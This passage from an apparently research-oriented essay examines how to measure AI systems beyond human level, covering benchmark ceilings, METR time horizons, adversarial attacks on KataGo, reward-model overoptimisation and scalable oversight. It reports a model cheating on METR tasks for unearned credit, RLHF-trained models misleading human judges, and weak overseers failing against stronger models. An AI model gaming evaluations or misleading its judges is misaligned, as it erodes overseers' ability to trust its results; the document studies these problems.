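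Later results also favor the explanation that the problems are harder. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to the solution list on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release, produced by a different model. Success was still uncommon for that model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems it had tried, or under a tenth. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, on 20 November. If the proof holds up, it will be very hard to argue that ability on set problems doesn't carry over to open ones.

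The contrast between 97.6% and 3% is therefore weak evidence of failed transfer. Even a perfect score on the Erdős set would not show that a model can do everything mathematicians do. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures solving problems, not finding them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Researchers would need to test models on both skills, because they can't infer one from the other.

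### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a measure closer to the one Burden recommends. Instead of the share of tasks a model completes, it reports how long a task the model can handle, where the length of a task is the time a skilled human needs for it. Most of the tasks involve software. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

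p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a human takes to do it, and β is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, h, is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time.

This avoids some of the trouble with percentages, since adding a hundred easy tasks should barely change h. It assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for the model. That is generally true, but this kind of link would not hold for Burden's chess program.

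METR's task-length measure has little data for the most capable models. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails about that often, and it has few tasks long enough for these models. It has timed skilled people on only a few of those tasks and has to estimate the times for the rest, presumably because paying experts to spend days on a task is expensive. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

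An invented example shows how sensitive the estimate becomes. In it, β is 1, so the odds of success are h/t, and the ten longest tasks in the set each take people 16 hours.

| Long tasks completed | Odds of success | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 7 to 3 | 37 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 4 to 1 | 64 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 9 to 1 | 144 hours |
| 10 of 10 | – | no upper limit |

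A single additional success near the top more than doubles the estimate. In practice, the shorter tasks make the curve somewhat more stable, but they provide almost no information about tasks that take a week.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and in some runs the model cheated, getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those runs. The estimate is lower if cheated runs count as failures than if they count as successes, and with so few long tasks, a handful of runs can change it enormously. METR did not consider the figures robust. The range is so wide that Sol could be an ordinary improvement on earlier models or a huge one.

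### Ceilings, faulty items and real breakdown

People often describe all these cases as benchmarks "breaking", but they are different problems and call for different remedies.

A ceiling means that a test gives no information above a certain level. As Burden notes, two systems that both score 99% may differ greatly in ability if the test has no items left that separate them. Tier 4 has now reached this point, and so have METR's tasks for the strongest models, though this is harder to see because the fitted curve still produces a number. The remedy for a ceiling is harder items. Reaching one is not evidence that a high score is undeserved, just as it was not for the able 17-year-olds who found the SAT too easy.

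The original FrontierMath had many faulty items, and such items matter more as models improve. If 5% of the answers in a marking key are wrong, those errors account for about a tenth of the marks lost by a model that can solve half of the sound problems, but 84% of the marks lost by one that can solve 99% of them. At that point the test mostly measures errors in the key, and a model could even gain marks by learning to reproduce them. Somebody has to check the key, and using harder items doesn't help because they are also harder to check.

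In extremal Goodhart, the test items are sound but poor work produces a high score, and only an independent check can reveal the problem. The Erdős results partly check the Tier 4 scores because they require proofs that Lean accepts. They suggest that Astra's mathematical ability is real, but they can't show that all of its Tier 4 answers came from sound reasoning.

The cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol is more worrying. If cheated runs count as successes, a model can gain a longer time horizon by getting better at finding loopholes, and it may be most likely to use one when solving the task honestly would take very long. METR could report the three different figures only because it checked how the model had achieved its successes.

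### Reed's argument about laboratory measures

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects this kind of breakdown on a much larger scale. He thinks that AI systems doing AI research by themselves, without much contact with the world outside the data centre, would keep improving on their benchmarks but only appear to approach superintelligence. He is arguing against the view that such systems would quickly improve each other until they surpass people at everything.

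Reed's premise is that models become good at what they practise. Programming offers plenty to practise on, because the written code is the work. For most other jobs, the available text only describes the work or gives advice about it. Reed compares learning from this text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He doesn't think more efficient learning would solve the problem, because the relevant data don't exist for many tasks.

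He also doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap. An isolated system has no way to measure whether its simulated practice is making it better at the real task. Some of the information it needs, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until people respond to a real product. So models would have to learn most skills through slow and expensive use in the economy.

Reed's best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software. He says the people who maintain that software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. That is a serious gap between score and quality, but it isn't yet extremal Goodhart, because maintainers might reject the same share at every score level. To show that the relation between score and quality changes at the top, someone would have to find that the share they accept falls as scores rise.

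The best reply comes from a commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum version, who argues that the ability to handle new tasks may arrive in sudden jumps. Researchers have seen small models memorise their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, start to get new examples right, which they call grokking. If something similar happens on a larger scale, the piecemeal progress Reed describes could end without much warning. The commenter also argues that some industries, perhaps online business software, are easy to enter and could supply plenty of practice cheaply.

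On industries, the commenter concedes most of Reed's case and disputes only how slow the process would be. The point about steps is more damaging if true, but the commenter admits that nobody knows where the threshold is, so for now it is a reason to be less confident in Reed's forecast but not to expect the opposite.

Mathematics is a poor test of this disagreement. Reed makes an exception for programming, and the same exception seems to cover proofs, since a system with a copy of Lean can check its proofs without feedback from outside the data centre. The rapid progress on open problems since he wrote in May is therefore about what he should have expected. His argument has more force for the choice of which theorems to prove, because that depends on what mathematicians find worth knowing, which a system can learn only from them.

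## Chess and Go: ratings beyond human play

Burden imagined a chess program that could beat the world champion but lose to an amateur, and something close to it exists in Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022, is far better than any professional, but it loses nearly every game to another program that amateurs can beat.

Every game of chess or Go has a result, and nobody needs to understand the moves to record who won. The results therefore provide a ground truth even in the superhuman range, but a rating based on them can still mislead.

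### How Elo ratings go past the human range

Chess organisations measure strength with Elo ratings, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. Players gain points when they do better than the ratings predicted and lose points when they do worse. If A's rating is D points above B's, A's expected score per game is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 91%, so A should score about ten points for every one that B scores. A lead of 800 points gives 100 to 1.

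The Elo formula predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change none of its predictions. The world chess federation, FIDE (2023), calls its scale arbitrary. The formula fits human results fairly well. In 836 games between players exactly 400 points apart, the favourites scored 88.2%, according to ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*.

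Very large rating gaps are hard to measure directly. A program 1,200 points above the best human would drop about one point in a thousand games, so a match of a hundred games could hardly distinguish that gap from one of 2,000 points. Testers get around this by using programs of intermediate strength to link the best programs to the best humans. They can do this because the rating formula implies that odds multiply. If A is a 10 to 1 favourite against B, and B is a 10 to 1 favourite against C, then A should be a 100 to 1 favourite against C, even if A and C never meet.

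CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, rated 562 programs from 808,907 games of a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. Stockfish 18 ranked first with a rating of 4103. The highest rating any human has reached in ordinary chess is 2882. The gap of about 1,200 points is only a rough guide because the two ratings come from separate pools of players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used a similar ladder to estimate KataGo's strength. They started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. They assumed it would win at least 90% of games against the world's best player, rated 3845, and used games between programs to rate KataGo relative to it. This gave KataGo a rating of about 4500 with modest computation per move, which predicts 43 wins for each loss against the best human. A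 20–0 record is compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%, but using 83% instead of 90% would lower the estimate by only about 120 points.

The weaker assumption is that odds multiply. It requires strength to be *transitive*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Wang and colleagues found an opponent for which this fails badly.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

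KataGo's neural network suggests moves for a given position and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then searches possible continuations before it moves, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. The program learned by playing against itself.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned what works against KataGo rather than against good players generally.

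Their first adversary exploited a scoring technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules for computer Go give no credit for territory that still contains enemy stones, even stones that are certain to be captured. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

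They then trained a new adversary, which found a real weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group and then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a clearly superhuman setting. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

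The adversary loses to amateurs, but people can copy its trick. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a KataGo bot online. He won even when the bot started with nine free stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo, or odds of 36 to 1, would put it about 620 points above KataGo, at over 5100. An amateur who beats the adversary would need an even higher rating, but KataGo beats amateurs easily.

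### Average strength and the worst opponent

A rating summarises results against the opponents a player has actually met. That is an average, while strength against every opponent is a minimum. If w(x) is KataGo's chance of beating opponent x, then

average strength = mean of w(x) over the opponents in the pool

strength against everyone = lowest w(x) over all possible opponents

If one opponent in 10,000 used the ring attack, KataGo's average win rate would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, but its lowest win rate against any opponent would be 3% or less.

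A human player's average performance is a decent guide to their worst. A professional who has beaten hundreds of strong players will not lose 97 games in 100 to someone whom amateurs beat. There were reasons to expect the same of KataGo. In self-play, the opponent learns along with the program and ought to punish its weaknesses, and idealised versions of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw.

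Finding this weakness took strong optimisation against KataGo itself. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances is a proxy for its real chances, calibrated in training on positions from its own games, where large rings under attack were presumably rare. The adversary learned to reach positions where the estimate was high but the real chances were poor. The rating still predicts KataGo's results against people who are simply trying to play good Go, but it is much weaker evidence that KataGo understands every position better than a human does.

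### Attempts to repair KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

The simplest fix was to train KataGo on positions with ring-shaped groups. Its developer began starting a small share of training games from such positions in December 2022, and the original adversary stopped winning. After further training, though, an adversary using a ring attack won 65% of games against the network of December 2023 at 4,096 visits. Another adversary won 91% at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, even at 65,536 visits.

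They also ran an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The final KataGo could beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although its training had used only about a quarter as much computing power. An adversary from outside the arms race won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the extra training gave some protection.

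The remaining repair was to use a different kind of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that it evaluates groups with a local rule that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a transformer. The program still lost 78% of games to a ring attack, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. They suspect self-play is a cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never discover certain strategies.

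Humans find the different ring attacks about equally easy to stop, but the programs seem to have learned defences against particular versions rather than the general idea. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, so training on enough different attacks might work. Producing those attacks is harder. In the arms race, attack took 18 times as much computing power as defence.

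Methods that find weaknesses with less computation may help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which a given program plays badly, without training an adversary. No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have matched newer KataGo networks against freshly trained adversaries, so it is unclear whether the flaw persists.

### Consistency checks

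The result of a game doesn't show which moves were mistakes, and no human can reliably identify a superhuman player's mistakes. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for mistakes without knowing the right answers. Suppose a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. At least one of these forecasts must be wrong, because a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage.

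In general, a check pairs a relation P between questions with a relation Q between answers. Whenever questions satisfy P, their *true* answers must satisfy Q, so if a model's answers to those questions violate Q, at least one of them is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and its rating should stay the same in each of these cases:

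- Someone rotates or reflects the board in a position without pawns or castling, where direction makes no difference.
- A player makes the only legal move.
- A player makes the move that Leela itself recommends.
- White and Black swap positions, along with the turn to move.

The table gives the share of cases in which the rating changed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
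|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

The rows are not quite comparable. For rotations and reflections, Fluri and colleagues generated artificial positions, tried seven versions of each and recorded the largest difference, which gave Leela more chances to fail. The positions in the other rows came from a database of games.

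Large failures are rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that let White force checkmate. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. An eightfold increase in search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An evolutionary search for difficult positions found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did. Stockfish also failed every type of test on some positions.

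Fluri and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now old models, on forecasting. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2. GPT-4 failed in 10.9% of cases when giving probabilities for an event and its opposite, in 12.5% when answering paraphrased questions, and in 58.8% on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. In a test on bail decisions, for 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse criminal record.

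*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) takes up a related question, the geometric stability of language models' chess evaluations.

A failed check proves that a model has made a mistake, though it doesn't show which answer is wrong. Passing proves much less, because a chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all four checks. Similarly, a forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance would pass the checks on opposites, paraphrases and Bayes' rule.

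A model can also be consistently wrong. If KataGo misjudges a ring-shaped group, it may well misjudge the mirror image in the same way. Its estimate collapses just before the group is captured, so comparing estimates from one move to the next would reveal the error, but only in a game where someone has already set up the attack.

When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, it failed fewer consistency checks on opposites (2.9%, down from 10.9%) but more on paraphrases (17.3%, up from 12.5%) and Bayes' rule (68.6%, up from 58.8%). They regard this as only a small piece of evidence, but it suggests that training a model to pass a known list of checks could make those checks less informative about the model's other answers.

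### Human ideas of good play

Before programs became this strong, people judged play by other proxies. Chess beginners learn to count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and the side with more points usually wins. Strong players always knew of exceptions, and programs have found many more, giving up pieces for advantages that may take dozens of moves to appear. Stockfish once relied on a formula built from features chosen by human experts. Its developers replaced the formula with a neural network, which wins more games.

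Expert commentary has similar limits. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, commentators at first thought one of the program's moves was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the move became famous for its originality. Professionals had also long discouraged invading a corner very early in the game, but they adopted the practice after programs kept succeeding with it. In both cases the experts changed their minds because of results. If they had graded individual moves without seeing any results, they would probably have marked some of the best ones as errors.

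In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) study how to tell whether a classifier is more accurate than people when the only labels available are human ones, such as people's judgments of a sentence's sentiment. Two people who are both right must agree. So as long as one person being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, their average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average rate of agreement. If pairs of people agree 64% of the time, they are right at most 80% of the time on average. A model that matches the majority label in 85% of cases would then be more accurate than the average person.

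This conclusion also assumes that where the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. That may not be true of a model that learned from human labels. The method can't reveal a large lead either, because even a perfect model would match the majority only as often as the majority was right.

### Winning a game and doing good mathematics

Like chess and Go, mathematics has exact rules, and Lean can enforce them as reliably as a chess program rejects illegal moves. But a proof's validity shows only that it followed the rules, not that it achieved anything comparable to winning a game. Nearly all of the infinitely many true statements are worthless, and a system could prove millions of new facts about the sums of large numbers without doing anything mathematicians would value.

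Solving a mathematical problem stated in advance is something like winning a game. When Astra disproved the Erdős conjecture about graphs, the result was as clear as checkmate. But someone had to choose that conjecture, and no rule determines whether it was a good choice. Mathematicians often need decades to decide whether a definition or theory was worth having, and they may never agree.

Mathematics also has no equivalent of the games between programs that extend chess Elo ratings past the human range. The rules of chess decide who wins those games. Two systems that produce theorems can race to solve the same problem, but if they work on different problems, a judge has to compare the results. Those comparisons could produce Elo ratings, but the ratings would measure how often the judge prefers a system's results.

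A weakness can matter less in mathematics than in Go. An opponent who knows KataGo's weakness can exploit it in every game, but a correct proof of a great theorem stays correct however many other theorems the system fails to prove. The ring attack is a closer parallel for a system trained to produce theorems that some judge will rate as important. Such a system could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes as the attack exploits KataGo's, but there would be no final capture to expose them.

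## Reward models and weaker judges, tested where the answer is known

Researchers can detect a judge's mistakes if they hold back a more reliable measure of quality, such as an answer key or a much better judge. They let an AI system optimise for the weaker judge's ratings, then compare those ratings with the held-back measure. The comparison shows whether quality fell while the ratings rose, and roughly when the fall began.

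Much of this work uses reward models. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to score answers so that the difference in score predicts which one people will prefer. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. A reward model works like a rating list for answers, except that it also rates answers nobody has compared.

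### A large model in place of human preferences

Measuring how far a reward model can be trusted takes many human comparisons, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard for a good answer. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised answers against a small model's scores and scored the same answers with the gold model.

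They optimised in two ways, best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the answering model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

To put a number on optimisation pressure, they used the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the optimised process has moved from the original model. If the original model gives answer y with probability π₀(y), and the optimised process gives it with probability π(y), then

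KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)), over answers y drawn from π

KL divergence is measured here in nats because the logarithm is natural. A process that draws answers until one falls in the original model's top 1% has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, the value is log n − (n − 1)/n, though *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes this as only an upper bound. The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

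Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the average gold score, counted from the original model's average. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. The best-of-n curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

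On the best-of-n curve, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats.

| Answers generated (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Real quality (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
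| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 4.44 | 0.50 |

Over 70% of the possible gain comes from the first ten answers. The later decline is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers, and the gain would not disappear until that number reached about 200 billion. Someone who picks the best of a few hundred answers may never see a decline.

Reinforcement learning can go much further from the original model than best-of-n can. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before real quality began to fall. On the reinforcement learning curve, quality returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, so a peak at 10 nats would mean that the whole gain is gone at about 74. These figures don't apply to best-of-n, because reinforcement learning takes far more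 KL divergence to achieve the same gain.

Larger reward models did better, and α and β changed smoothly with their size. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data helped, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. They also optimised an answering model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. The larger model gained less because it started from better answers, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. That is mildly reassuring about stronger systems, though they tested only two sizes.

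Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the steeper rise of the small model's own score to regressional Goodhart, and β mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons the reward model learned from, it may score longer answers higher without limit, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than any in those comparisons. Adversarial Goodhart probably played no part, because the models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for systems that are.

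### Which parts of the result have held up

An imperfect reward model does not necessarily cause a fall in real quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example, a score that equals real quality plus a constant. The score is wrong for every answer but ranks them all correctly, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, treat real quality as a fixed function of the reward model's score. They prove that as n grows, the average quality of best-of-n can only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement.

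The rise and fall also occurs when answers are checked against an answer key instead of scored by another model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With ordinary reward models, the share of correct answers first rose as n increased, then fell. The paper also describes a correction that lowers the scores of answers where the reward model is likely to be unreliable, and with it accuracy kept rising. This works well on school problems, where an atypical answer is usually a bad one. But exceptionally good research may also be atypical, and the same correction could lower its score.

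The exact formulas are less certain than the general shape. Some newer methods train a model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve with log d also fits results from these methods, with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence itself. But a parabola in d, the form Gao and colleagues had proposed only for best-of-n, fits about as well as the log d curve.

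### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied the missing formula for data four years later, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest achievable real quality grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

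They explain that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and contain no information about any others, so the most anyone can do is find the best of those 2M. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 2M draws is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. This limit is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as much human judgment raises it by less than 40%.

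The formula accounts for 95% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. For the smallest reward models, log M without the square root fit about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. The explanation also assumes that each answer's quality is unrelated to that of any other. A judge who learned general principles from the comparisons could apply them to new answers and might beat the limit. The reward models presumably learned some general principles, but their progress was still slow.

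### Accuracy on a fixed test

There is now direct evidence that the natural way to choose a judge, testing several on the same examples and taking the most accurate, can go wrong. The company that validated its exam on human candidates made the same mistake.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, had language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters judge short stories, while a hidden judge with 32 billion parameters defined which story was better. Some of the small judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The judges that reasoned agreed with the hidden judge more often on a fixed set of human stories. But when Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight settings. Averaged over all eight, the hidden judge rated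 their best writers 126 Elo points above those trained by the reasoning judges. Even among versions of a single judge, one that was right 79.2% of the time on the fixed set trained a better writer than a later one that was right 82.3% of the time.

This doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse, because the two kinds of judge also had different training. The hidden judge also gave only verdicts, so it may have favoured writers trained by judges like itself. When Raychev and colleagues asked another model to compare the stories, it preferred those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with chance. Earlier studies also support the more general finding that accuracy on a fixed set is a poor guide to what happens under optimisation.

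Part of the reason may be that mistakes about the best answers matter more than mistakes about the worst. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that favors answers in proportion to e^(su), where u is the answer's rank from 0 to 1 and s is the strength of optimisation. With s = 10, the top tenth of answers gets 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth gets less than 0.01%. A judge that reversed the order of the bottom tenth would barely change the result, but the same error in the top tenth would do serious damage. In the paper's calculations, a judge that ranks only the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible outcome at moderate optimisation strength.

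This result would be encouraging if it held generally, but it seems to conflict with Kwa and colleagues' example of a judge who rates the best work perfectly but sometimes gives ordinary work a top rating. The two results rest on different assumptions. Zhang and colleagues assume that answers of the same quality always get the same score and that scores have the same distribution as real quality, so if the best answers have the top scores, no other answers can. A judge of research therefore needs to recognise excellent work and never mistake ordinary work for it. The second requirement becomes harder to meet as the system produces more ordinary work to choose from.

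### Asking the better judge again

Developers usually respond to overoptimisation by collecting new comparisons on the system's latest answers and retraining the reward model. In terms of the company's exam, this extends the calibrated range as the system improves.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the process for four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. After one round, pushing the answering model beyond a distance of about 200 nats drove its gold score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at that distance. Keeping comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. A small amount of overoptimisation remained with every method, and most methods improved little after the third round. Models that had already overoptimised were hard to repair, and the most reliable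 approach was to start again from the original model each round.

The remedy works because the gold model can judge the new answers as well as it judged the old ones. Human experts can do the same as long as they can understand the system's work. If they can't tell whether its latest work is good, new comparisons will cover that work, but the judgments won't be reliable.

### Strong students of weak teachers

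A system might nevertheless learn more from a weak judge than the judge knows. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by having a small model label examples, mistakes included, and training a much stronger model on the labels. They compared the result with the same strong model trained on correct labels, and measured

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

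where "ceiling" is the score of the strong model with correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an experiment in which a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 language tasks. The student performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, better than its teacher but short of what it could do with correct labels. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for trusting its own confident answers recovered most of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's performance with correct labels. Students did much worse at predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, typically recovering only about a tenth of the gap. This is the task most like judging research,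 since it has no answer beyond people's preferences.

The strong student could often ignore its teacher's mistakes because it had already learned how to do the task from human text and needed the labels mainly to identify the task. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for superhuman abilities, which human text can't demonstrate directly. They also note that a strong model may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because it has seen so many human errors.

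### Debate and persuasion

A second model can also help a judge by pointing out the first model's mistakes. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two language models read a long passage and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the passage but saw the debate, including quotations that a program had confirmed were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Language-model judges improved from 48% to 76%. More persuasive debaters also made the judges more accurate, presumably because a false answer is harder to defend when an opponent can quote the text.

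Any of these judges could have answered the questions by reading the passage, so they lacked information, not ability. Someone judging a proof beyond their understanding can read every line but still can't follow it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics. Debate again helped judges who couldn't see the text. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model, debate was not reliably better than letting the judge answer alone.

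The size of the gap between judge and system also matters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to oversee the other. When the overseer was 400 Elo points weaker in general ability, it succeeded in about 52% of debates but only 9% to 14% of rounds in the other three games. Success rates fell further as the gap grew.

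In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win approval, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, with no opposing argument to consider. Training made the answers more convincing but not more often correct, though nobody had instructed the models to mislead. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a passage and by 18 for programming problems.

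This apparently clear case of optimisation against a human judge may be largely due to how Wen and colleagues set up the training. Lukas Fluri, Micah Carroll and a co-author later reviewed the code and reported serious bugs that made the reward unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they did not find the original effect. The result is therefore weaker evidence than its frequent citation suggests, though the time limit is realistic enough, since referees also have limited time.

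### The dispute over checking and producing

These experiments stem from a disagreement about whether checking work is easier than producing it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking is much easier in most fields, including research. If he is right, people could get good research from systems far more capable than themselves, because they would only need to recognise it.

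John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). Computer scientists often study problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a large number, but they chose those problems for that reason. It is easy to write a program that will eventually stop, but no general method can tell whether a program someone else wrote will stop. Wentworth also argues, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), that ordinary products are full of faults that buyers never notice. Buyers have plenty of choice and every reason to check, yet they still end up with products that could easily have been better.

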